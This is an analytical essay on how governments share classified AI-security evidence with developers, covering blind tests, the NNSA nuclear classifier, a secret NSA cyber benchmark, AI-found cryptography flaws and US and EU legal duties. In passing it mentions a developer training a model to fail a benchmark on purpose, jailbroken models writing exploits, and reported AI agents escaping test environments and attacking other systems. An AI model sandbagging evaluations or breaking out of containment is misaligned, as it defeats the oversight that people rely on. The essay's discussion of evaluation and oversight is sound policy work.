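A tear-line report is an unclassified version of a secret report, written so that people without clearance can act on it. The name comes from a line across the page, and the text below the line can be safely detached and passed on. The author should first work out what the recipient has to do, then cut everything the recipient doesn't need in order to do it. An FBI agent gave the Democratic National Committee a list of times but blacked out the network addresses, which the committee needed most.

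A better example is the NSA's (2026) December 2 advisory on encryption, which told operators of sensitive government systems to list the algorithms they use and replace the vulnerable ones, starting with equipment that is hard to update later. The advisory didn't name the newly discovered flaw behind part of this advice, and it didn't need to, because the remedy is the same whichever old algorithm is weak. AI models can seldom be repaired without such details, since engineers usually need examples of an attack to train a filter against it.

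If a developer has a few engineers with security clearances and access to a secure room, the agency can show them the evidence there. The engineers can ask questions and spot simple mistakes, such as a test of the wrong model version, but they can't explain to uncleared colleagues why a new filter is necessary. US agencies normally clear only US citizens, which excludes many AI researchers. Clearances also take months, so a developer has to arrange them before any warning comes.

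Access to secrets can also make people reluctant to speak. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes this problem among the cryptographers who knew about the December findings. As Soghoian understood it, they were sworn to secrecy, and speaking out could have cut them off from the most significant event of their careers. An engineer with a security clearance who doubts an agency's warning may feel the same pressure.

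In a supervised demonstration, officials use the secret technique in front of the developer's engineers but hide the inputs. The engineers should choose the target, for instance a program they wrote that morning with one flaw planted in it, so that nobody can prepare the answer. The demonstration has to run on a copy of the model in a secure facility, because the developer's ordinary servers would log the inputs. The engineers can confirm that the copy is the same model by comparing a digital fingerprint of its weights with the original's.

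Demonstrations work best for dramatic failures. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a blog post about attacks on encryption, explains that anyone can check a complete attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the keys, but that a modest speed-up is much harder to verify, and even a formal proof may need experts to confirm that it proves the right thing. Likewise, an official can show in an hour that a jailbroken model writes working exploits, but would need a trial with many hackers to show that it makes a skilled hacker 30% faster.

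A neutral expert reads the evidence and gives both sides a short conclusion on questions such as whether the flaw is real, how severe it is and whether the requested step is proportionate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests drawing such experts from federally funded research centres, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and units of the non-profit MITRE. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. However, under the proposal the Defense Department would designate the assessors, and the NSA is part of that department. The centres would therefore be more independent of the developer than of the agency whose work they were checking. It would be better for both sides to agree on the expert. Katie Moussouris, who read the Amazon report in June, was well qualified,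 but only Anthropic had chosen her.

In a blind test, the agency holds the answer key. The developer might write 300 prompts, run its filter on them, and ask the agency to mark which ones the filter should have blocked. Each yes-or-no mark reveals at most one bit of information, so 300 marks reveal at most 300 bits, about as much as 38 characters of text. Even one bit can be too much if a prompt contains a weapon design and the mark confirms that it would work, so the agency must be free to leave some prompts unmarked.

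In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement must be mathematically precise, so this method can't prove a claim as vague as "this model is dangerous".

### The nuclear-safeguard project

The best worked example combines a shareable document with a blind test. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, began assessing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, published in August 2025, agency staff spent a year attacking the models in a secure environment before the agency and the company began to build a defence.

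The NNSA used that work to draw up a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team was allowed to read. Anthropic's staff learned which signs to look for, but not necessarily the weapons knowledge that explains why those signs matter. They used the list to build a classifier that labels conversations as they happen.

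Testing raised a second secrecy problem, because the NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran the classifier on these and sent the results to the NNSA, whose staff checked the labels. The two sides then refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.

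In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) led with the overall figure, and most of Anthropic's own announcement used it too, but that figure depends on the share of dangerous prompts in the test. Because every error was a missed dangerous prompt, that share must have been about 3.8 ÷ 5.2, or 73%, which is far higher than in real traffic.

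The mixture also weakens the finding of no false alarms. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags almost 4% of harmless conversations would still have a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of those 80. If the true false-alarm rate is 1%, and 10 in every 10,000 conversations on nuclear subjects are dangerous, the classifier would flag about 100 harmless conversations for every nine or ten dangerous ones.

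The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a portion of real traffic. During a period of news about the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing current events. Anthropic then summarised several flagged conversations together, which gave enough context to clear them. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. That is encouraging, but they were using deliberately alarming prompts, which a careful spy would avoid. Anthropic gave no detection rate for real traffic, which would be hard to measure because nobody knows how many dangerous conversations the classifier misses.

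Anthropic also has to trust that the NNSA's list of indicators is complete. The agency may have left out an indicator because it was too sensitive to share, and a good test score wouldn't reveal the omission because the test prompts were based on the agency's examples. The NNSA could check for omissions by running its own secret prompts in its secure environment and reporting only the number of misses.

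The method suits nuclear weapons particularly well because the basic science behind them changes slowly, so a list that takes a year to write stays useful. A list of signs of a cyberattack might be out of date before the agency cleared it for release. The project is therefore a good model for preparing safeguards in advance, but of little use to an official with an urgent warning. Anthropic said it would share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, which could save them some work.

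### The secret benchmark in Order 14409

The US government has chosen a much less open arrangement for cyber capabilities. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director judges whether models meet a threshold on a classified benchmark, and agencies share the results with developers "as appropriate".

The order doesn't define "appropriate" or set a deadline or minimum content for what agencies share. One developer could receive a full report while another receives a single number, a yes or no, or nothing.

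There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. Some may involve software flaws that nobody has fixed. A developer that had the questions could also train its model on them, and the score would no longer measure general ability. Or it could train the model to fail them to avoid the label. These reasons don't apply to the score, the number of attempts or the general type of task.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges who meets it, so no outsider with the right expertise can catch the agency's errors. The federation proposes research centres that would check the assessments, though cleared agencies would still make the final decision. This would add time, and the developer still wouldn't see the questions, but a second team would at least have looked at them.

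Without such a check, a developer can test a secret benchmark for consistency. It could submit several models at once, including an old one and two copies of the new one under different labels. If the old model outscores the new one, or the copies get very different results, something is wrong with the benchmark. It could also submit the new model with and without safeguards to see how much the safeguards lower the score. If the NSA puts a model far above the threshold but the model does no better on public tests than one already on sale, the developer can ask the NSA about that discrepancy.

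The agencies would have to agree to this. Even then, the developer would not learn whether the tasks resemble real attacks or whether the threshold is set at the right level. Its engineers also can't repair a safeguard using a score alone. They would need to know at least what type of task the model succeeded at and whether it succeeded despite the safeguards.

A mistaken result may do a developer more harm than the official rules suggest, since those rules make early access for the government voluntary. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported for Axios that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compared this to "a secret regulatory regime", though the article names neither the models nor the officials behind the account.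 The account is hard to reconcile with the order's disclaimer of any licensing power. If it is accurate, developers have been changing their releases because of results they may not be able to inspect.

### When the laboratories hold the secret

In December 2026, AI developers were the ones who held dangerous findings, and the government reportedly asked them to stop looking for more. The findings concerned cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private.

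Anthropic had published similar work before. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a deliberately weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use, so publication put nobody at immediate risk. On November 30 the company also published theoretical attacks on lattice cryptography, one basis of "post-quantum" encryption, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers.

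The secret findings were separate from these and affected encryption already in use. According to VandeHei, at least three developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google, told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre that they were making unexpectedly fast progress. They had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

Accounts of the government's response conflict. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a New York Times story, based on people familiar with the matter, that the NSA asked the two companies to halt this research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. VandeHei also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, but said it was unclear whether every company had complied. By December 8 the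 NSA was disputing such reports, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. No request has been published, and the dispute may partly be about wording, since the agency could have asked for a pause in one narrow field and still consistently say that it isn't slowing AI.

On December 5 the two companies released a joint statement on Anthropic's site (2026). They wrote that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, had promptly told the government, and had consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They neither mentioned a request to pause nor announced a pause. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Both were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Limiting who can see the results meets part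 of the reported request, but the companies can still continue the research.

The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award and co-invented the zero-knowledge proof. In her 2026 article, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, she supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, because defenders need time to assess it and respond. But she opposes slowing discovery itself, since nobody can assume that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Her argument doesn't depend on that company, and others without the same stake have made it.

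In *AI's Cryptography Breakthroughs Present a Danger—and an Opportunity* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier rejects a pause because freely available models are only a few months behind the best ones. If so, a pause would gain a few months at most. That would help Anthropic and OpenAI somewhat, since they have brought their own move to post-quantum encryption forward to the first half of 2027. It would help everyone else much less. Schneier recalls that companies such as Microsoft took a decade to replace one outdated algorithm in the 1990s and 2000s.

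The best argument for a pause is that an attack nobody has developed can't be stolen. VandeHei reported that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work, and the laboratories are responsible for their own security. But the companies had already found the weaknesses, so a pause would keep only later improvements from being stolen, while better security would protect the existing findings too. The government also learned of the weaknesses only because the companies were looking for them and chose to report them. If a report leads to a request to stop work, developers may be slower to report what they find next.

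Anthropic and OpenAI were in a much better position than Anthropic had been in June, because they had the technical details and could judge the danger themselves. They may not have known what the government knew, such as whether a foreign service already had the same attack. Schneier cites evidence that the NSA knew of this type of attack a decade ago. If it did, the agency might have wanted to protect the public, its own code-breaking, or both, and a company that gets a request without reasons can't tell which. Many cryptographers already distrust the agency, as Soghoian notes, so such doubts come easily.

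The public had neither side's information. On December 2 the NSA described a "significant threat" and called for an immediate change of encryption. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes a statement from the same day in which the NSA and two other offices wrote that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Both can be true, because replacing encryption takes years and spies can store messages now to read later, but few people could have worked that out from the two texts. Without the details, people online guessed that common encryption was completely broken and that banks had only days or weeks, as Johnson (2026) describes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*.

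Cryptocurrency prices plunged. A US official eventually said, "People don't need to hoard food" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *AI labs confirm key encryption flaws, working with Trump admin to address*). The calmer joint statement of December 5 revealed no method, so officials and companies could probably have issued a similar one three days earlier.

Naming the weak algorithm would have been a harder choice. Defenders would have known what to replace first, but attackers would also have known where to point their own AI models, and knowing that a weakness exists makes it easier to find. Neither the companies nor the government had named the algorithm by December 6. Within days, Schneier wrote about an attack on elliptic-curve algorithms, which protect much internet traffic and many blockchains. If that is right, withholding the name may have gained defenders less than a week.

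## When a government must give its reasons

An agency with good cause to keep its evidence secret may still legally owe a developer some explanation. Notice means the government tells the developer what it has decided. Reasons are the facts and the law behind the decision. A hearing is a chance to respond, in writing or in person, to someone who can still change the outcome. A hearing is of little use without reasons, because the developer has to guess what it is responding to.

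US export law entitles a developer to little more than notice of an order. The EU's AI Act also requires reasons for the order and, in most cases, a hearing.

| Government action | Notice | Reasons | Hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US warning or request without legal force | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| US is-informed letter | Yes | A legal ground, but no duty to state facts | None beforehand; the company may apply for a licence |
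| US fine for breaking export rules | Yes | Yes | Yes, before a fine |
| EU request for information | Yes | Legal basis and purpose | A dialogue, if the AI Office offers one |
| EU restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | Yes | The "exact grounds" | At least ten working days to respond, or a hearing afterwards if the matter is urgent |

### How an is-informed letter works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of "dual-use" goods, software and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. Most of these rules are public and apply to everyone, unlike an is-informed letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly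 to companies that export chips and chip-making equipment to China, often before issuing a broader public rule.

For the June 12 letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied partly on 15 CFR 744.22(b), which concerns foreign military intelligence. BIS introduced controls of this kind in its *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). The procedure, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, has five steps:

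1. The item must be "subject to" the export regulations.
2. BIS finds an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence in China, Russia or another listed country will use the item or get hold of it. The listed agencies include Russia's GRU.
3. BIS informs the company, either individually or through the Federal Register, that specified exports need a licence.
4. The company stops those exports or applies for a licence, and its application must include everything it knows about the military-intelligence use or user.
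5. BIS reviews the application with a presumption of denial.

The fourth step is awkward for a company that has received an unexplained warning, because BIS has withheld the facts that would help. Anthropic could have applied through the bureau's online portal, but it would have had to overcome a presumption without knowing what had led to it. According to the trade site Cyber Security News, the requirement had no end date and was to last until BIS revised or withdrew it in another letter.

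Under the deemed-export rule, if a French citizen on a temporary work visa reads controlled source code in San Francisco, that counts as an export to France. The rule does not cover US citizens or permanent residents.

An is-informed letter notifies only the company that receives it. Anthropic's customers, some of whom had built the models into their own products, learned of the order from Anthropic or the news. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to check whether foreign employees could still reach either model through internal tools or another provider.

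### Whether notice can be spoken

Section 744.22(b), as amended to September 2022, allows "specific notice" without defining it. It does not require the notice to be in writing, set a deadline for confirming spoken notice, or require BIS to state any facts.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Control Policy* is more precise in neighbouring sections 744.2 to 744.4, which cover exports for nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological weapons activities. Under those sections, BIS may give notice orally, but only a designated senior official can give or direct it. Signed written notice must follow within two working days, though it doesn't have to include the evidence.

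If BIS had used one of those sections at 1 pm on Friday, June 12, the licence requirement would have taken effect during the call, and the written notice could have come as late as Tuesday. Anthropic would have had to comply over the weekend without written notice. This rule is stricter on the government than the drug-recall rule in that it sets a deadline for the written notice, but it also makes the spoken notice binding, while a recall request is not.

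Because section 744.22 lacks the clause, it could mean either that spoken notice is valid without written follow-up or that only written notice counts. The second reading is fairer to a company facing criminal penalties. The question didn't arise in June, because nobody has suggested that the 1 pm call was itself a licence order, and Lutnick put the order in writing that evening.

### Why ordinary review does not apply

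Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an American company can usually make a federal agency explain its decisions. Agencies must publish most proposed rules for comment, and a court can strike down a decision as arbitrary if the agency can't justify it from the record. Congress removed most of these protections for export controls. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts the Commerce Department's functions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the rules on comment, formal hearings and judicial review.

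Civil fines are an exception, because the department may impose them only after notice and a hearing on the record. A developer can therefore demand a formal hearing only if it defies an is-informed letter and faces a fine. Defying a letter to get a hearing would be unwise, because a wilful violation is also a crime, with a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison.

The previous export law had a similar exemption. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, described licensing decisions under that law as "final and unreviewable". Cremean (2026) argues in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal that courts will uphold export decisions under the current statute.

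A company can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave it. The second argument is hard to win. In Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged its place on an export blacklist. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, required the company to show that the department had plainly violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute, which it failed to do. A court may therefore let a merely doubtful reading of the law stand even if most export lawyers think it is wrong.

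Lutnick could have explained more in June without breaching secrecy. Under section 4816 of the U.S. Code, the Commerce Department may set up a system to give classified information to businesses that deal in controlled items, and the government may issue the security clearances needed to receive it. Trump delegated these powers to the Commerce Secretary in 2018, but the department has no duty to use them.

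### Arguments over the June 12 letter

The main legal dispute is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. A user sends a prompt to Anthropic's servers and receives an answer, but not the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown notes that BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 treating remote access to cloud software as outside its export rules, provided no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June. In January, the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

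Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reaches a similar conclusion from the word "release". A deemed export requires the release of technology or source code to a foreign person, and BIS said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology alone is not enough. The essay anticipates that the government will point to distillation, in which a rival copies some of a model's abilities by training its own model on that model's answers. It replies with a comparison to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The rules exclude object code from deemed exports even though an expert can laboriously work back from it to the source code.

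The government has a better argument that certain answers are exports. Export law defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this arguably covers model outputs that help someone carry out a cyberattack. On that theory, Fable 5 could export something each time it wrote a working exploit for a foreign user, but not when it helped with a harmless task such as correcting the user's French. To justify a ban on all access, the government would have to show that the safeguards could not separate the two kinds of answer, a technical question on which the two sides disagreed on June 12. Rozenshtein nevertheless considered the overall legal framework "facially plausible".

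Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground" because the authorities it relied on were never designed for AI systems that the public uses through a software interface. The order could also face a First Amendment challenge, since courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser quoted in Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*, thought the letter so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access. Lutnick had required a licence for sending, taking or releasing "the model". If a user's prompt does none of these, Anthropic could have left Fable 5 online and restricted only who could handle the weights. Testing that reading would have been reckless, because Anthropic risked criminal penalties and Lutnick had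 reportedly confirmed by telephone that he wanted the model withdrawn. His spoken explanation had more practical effect than the letter's ambiguity.

#### The missing interagency process

Lutnick's other legal ground was section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 statute. The section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, lets the department impose interim controls, for example by telling a company that it now needs a licence. But these controls apply to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Subsection (a) calls for a process that involves several departments and includes a period for public notice and comment.

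In July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. According to S&P Global, he said that is-informed letters don't require the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licences do. That explanation is sufficient for section 744.22, which has no such requirement, but weak for section 4817, where the interagency process concerns how the government identifies the technology in the first place.

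The department could say that it had already consulted the public, because in November 2018 BIS asked for comments on 14 broad categories of emerging technology, including artificial intelligence. But it would be hard to read that request as identifying two models that Anthropic released almost eight years later. The government could also argue that interim controls would be useless in an emergency if each one had to wait for public comment. That is a good practical point, but it is hard to reconcile with the wording. Liccardo's office published a letter in which four House members asked the department about the same omission.

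Section 4817 also has mandatory exceptions, one of which protects material described in section 1702(b) of the emergency-powers statute, including "informational materials" such as publications and films. If a court decided that a model's answers belonged in that category, the exception would be the kind of clear limit that the textile company couldn't find. No court has yet ruled that they do, and the government would reply that a working exploit is a tool rather than informational material.

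#### A worldwide rule

The military-intelligence section targets particular countries, yet Lutnick's order covered every foreign national. The government can defend some of this breadth, because a Russian intelligence officer can use a French address and the section covers named agencies wherever they operate. But BIS may require a licence only for "specific" exports, and it is odd to call every use by every foreigner specific. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these provisions this way, though it noted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis to the department's fears about foreign intelligence services.

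The firm also suggests a more open route. BIS could work out which technical abilities worry it, then publish a control in 0Y521, a category for newly identified items. All developers would then know the threshold, although the details of any particular attack could stay secret.

#### The customer's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. It had built its platform on Fable 5 and claimed a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It argued that the order exceeded the 2018 statute, and The Next Web (2026) reported that the company also planned to ask for an injunction.

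The government lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the judge with nothing to undo. Legion could reply that the government may impose them again. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* quotes the final paragraph of the letter that ended the standoff, in which Commerce reserves the right to reconsider whether to reimpose the licence requirement. The department also didn't explain its reversal in much detail. In the June 26 letter described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick cited an evaluation of "diversion risks", but another developer couldn't tell from that which safeguards would be enough.

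### Ralls v. CFIUS and the right to see evidence

The most useful precedent for a developer that wants to see the government's evidence is a dispute over wind farms. In 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought several companies planning wind farms in Oregon, in and around restricted Navy airspace. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, ordered Ralls to stop construction. President Obama then ordered it to sell the companies. Ralls had filed papers with the committee and answered its questions, but nobody had shown it the evidence against the purchase.

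In Ralls v. CFIUS (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the government had taken Ralls's property without due process. Ralls was entitled to notice of the action, access to the unclassified evidence behind it, and a chance to rebut that evidence, but the government could keep classified evidence secret. Congress had barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the court allowed the claim to proceed because the bar did not clearly extend to a constitutional complaint about procedure.

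Anthropic was in a similar position on June 12. Dario Amodei spoke to senior officials several times, as Ralls had to the committee, but the court in Ralls's case did not accept conversation as a substitute for evidence. A company that doesn't know the government's concerns can't address them. Section 4821 probably wouldn't block a constitutional claim, since it removes statutory review without mentioning the Constitution.

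Showing a loss of property is a bigger obstacle. Ralls owned companies and land rights that the president forced it to give up. Anthropic still owned its models, and the order's terms allowed it to keep serving Americans. Courts have said for more than a century that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. Anthropic could answer that it already had contracts with customers, that many of the affected foreign nationals were in the United States, and that officials knew the order would close the service to everyone. The contract argument seems the strongest, because contract rights are a recognised form of property. A customer such as Legion would have a harder case, because the order was not addressed to it and courts seldom give due process to people whom an order harms only indirectly.

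The government would also argue that it had to act quickly. In North American Cold Storage v. Chicago (1908), the Supreme Court let health inspectors seize food they believed to be rotten and give the owner a hearing later. A model that might help attackers immediately could also justify acting before a hearing. But urgency wouldn't justify withholding the unclassified evidence for the next two and a half weeks, when the models were already offline.

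Even a complete victory under Ralls might have gained Anthropic little, because it already had Amazon's report, which was apparently the main unclassified document. The government would have had to confirm that the report was the basis of the order and hand over any unclassified material from the other companies that had called officials. It could still have kept the NSA's reading of the findings secret. A developer that had received no report would benefit more.

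### When pressure becomes coercion

Officials who never issue an order may avoid these questions about process. The Supreme Court set one limit on informal pressure in NRA v. Vullo (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, allegedly told the insurer Lloyd's that she would be less interested in its unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups, including the National Rifle Association (NRA). The justices unanimously let the NRA pursue its claim that she had used her power over insurers to punish its political advocacy.

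An official may criticise a company and try to persuade it. Pressure becomes unlawful coercion under Vullo if, in context, someone could reasonably understand it as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider several factors, none of them decisive on its own: the official's words and tone, whether the official has power over the listener, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

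By those measures, a 90-minute deadline backed by export controls looks like a threat. The request that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6 is less clear, since no account of it includes an explicit threat. Later remarks have made such requests harder to treat as optional. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the executive order's voluntary path. In October Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, told The Information that export controls could rein in AI developers (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

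But a threat alone doesn't violate the First Amendment. Officials may threaten to enforce a valid law for a legitimate purpose, as a health inspector does when telling a restaurant to clean its kitchen or close. Vullo allegedly wanted to silence the NRA, whereas an official who asks a developer to stop a model from writing exploits is trying to prevent a harmful act. Courts have not settled whether a model's answers are speech. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, early in the case, that a chatbot's output is speech.

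The doctrine fits better if a developer can show that safety was a pretext. Rozenshtein reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. He also reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Both facts give reason to suspect that the controls were retaliation for the company's public positions. But David Sacks denies any connection, and the jailbreak was real, so a court would have to decide whether officials would have acted without a retaliatory motive. Noble and McSherry (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, call the administration's approach to AI safety "haphazard at best" and at worst unconstitutional.

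A developer with no evidence of retaliation gets little help from Vullo. The case limits what officials may threaten and why, but it doesn't entitle anyone to the facts behind a sincere safety request. To get those facts, the developer would have to rely on due process, a statute or the official's goodwill.

### What the EU must tell a developer

Articles 90 to 94 of the EU's AI Act include rules on giving reasons. A case may start with the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the European Commission's AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel may send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model meets the conditions for stricter regulation. The alert must give reasons and include at least a contact point for the developer, a description of the relevant facts, and any other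 information the panel considers relevant.

Article 90's requirements for an alert are the closest thing in either legal system to a required form for a warning about a model. An alert consisting only of the words "national security threat" would not qualify. The panel sends its alert to the AI Office, and Article 90 doesn't oblige anyone to forward it to the developer. It also doesn't require the alert to include the prompts and outputs that an engineer would need to reproduce a jailbreak, though a description of the facts could include them.

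The Commission can then use powers that increase in severity:

| Article | What the Commission may do | What it must tell the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Legal basis, purpose, the information it wants, the deadline, and the fines for false or incomplete answers |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, with access to it through an interface or even its source code | Legal basis, purpose, reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing access |
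| 93 | Request compliance steps or risk reduction, or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | The exact grounds, through Article 94 |

The Act calls all of these "requests", but a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. They are therefore orders in the sense used for the June telephone calls. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer before using any of these powers. If the dialogue is about measures under Article 93 and the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

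The Commission can demand measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 doesn't expressly attach that condition to withdrawing a model, which is strange because withdrawal is more drastic. The general requirement that a measure be necessary and appropriate still applies.

#### The right to be heard

Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, a law on the supervision of products from toys to machinery. The authority must state the exact grounds for its decision, communicate it without delay, and explain how and by when the developer can challenge it. Before deciding, it must give the developer at least ten working days to respond.

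An authority may act before hearing the company if health, safety or another public interest that the law protects makes the decision so urgent that a prior hearing is impossible. It must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its decision. This exception covers only the timing of the hearing, so the authority must still state its exact grounds.

If the Commission had wanted Fable 5 withdrawn within 90 minutes, it could have tried to use this exception. Its decision would still have had to identify the alleged failure, and Anthropic could have challenged the decision before the EU's General Court. The requirement to state "exact grounds" probably doesn't entitle a developer to a copy of the jailbreak. A developer could request the Commission's file under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, but the right of access has exceptions for confidential material and business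 secrets.

EU courts have sometimes required more openness about secret evidence than Ralls does. In ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department (2013), Britain had refused to admit a man on security grounds, and the Court of Justice held that he must still be told the essence of the case against him. The case was about an individual's freedom of movement, so a company might not get the same protection. If the principle did apply, the Commission would have to give a developer at least a meaningful summary of secret grounds, much like a tear-line report.

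Article 2 of the AI Act leaves national security to the member states, so Articles 90 to 94 don't govern what a French or German intelligence service must say when it telephones a developer. European export law also has a version of the is-informed notice. Under Article 4 of the EU's dual-use regulation, a national authority can require a licence for an unlisted item by informing the exporter that the item may be intended for certain weapons or military uses. National law then largely determines what explanation the exporter gets, so not every European order comes with the AI Act's protections.

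#### The planned investigations

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules against developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped their test environments and hacked other systems.

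The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported in October that the Commission was already asking the two companies how they contain and test their models. If it did so under Article 91, it had to state the legal basis and purpose of each request. It has no such duty when it asks informally, so a developer would do well to ask whether a request is formal.

Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no power over these incidents, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission could reply that the agents affected real systems outside the laboratory, or that some of the models involved were already on sale. The companies can contest the Commission's power early, because it must state its legal basis when it demands information. Before imposing a fine, it must also send them its preliminary findings and let them respond.

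## What a developer should ask for before it acts

US law seldom entitles a developer to the facts behind a warning, so a developer often has to decide how to respond without them. It can watch the model more closely, tighten a filter, cut off some users or withdraw the model. The less disruptive steps need far less evidence than a withdrawal.

### The argument for acting first

Someone who wants developers to act on unexplained warnings could argue like this:

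1. Officials may know something about the model that the developer doesn't.
2. If they are right, the harm may be grave and permanent.
3. A pause is reversible.
4. The developer should therefore pause the model now and ask for reasons later.

The first premise is true of nearly every warning from an intelligence agency, so it proves little by itself. In June 2026, a body of the Five Eyes alliance (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned publicly that AI-powered attacks were months away, not years, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. The agencies may have had secret evidence, but their statement named no company, and no developer could have told from it whether its own model was at fault. A developer should ask the caller whether the government has evidence about this particular model that the developer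 hasn't seen. An official can usually answer yes or no without revealing the evidence. On June 12 the answer would have helped Anthropic, which had Amazon's report but didn't know whether officials had anything else.

Anthropic accepts the second premise for a model without strong safeguards. It says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Delay can also cause harm. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI said in August it could have reacted sooner to prevent its models' July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But a developer deciding whether to pause should count only the harm that the pause would prevent. If attackers can switch to another model that does the same work, a pause delays them only briefly.

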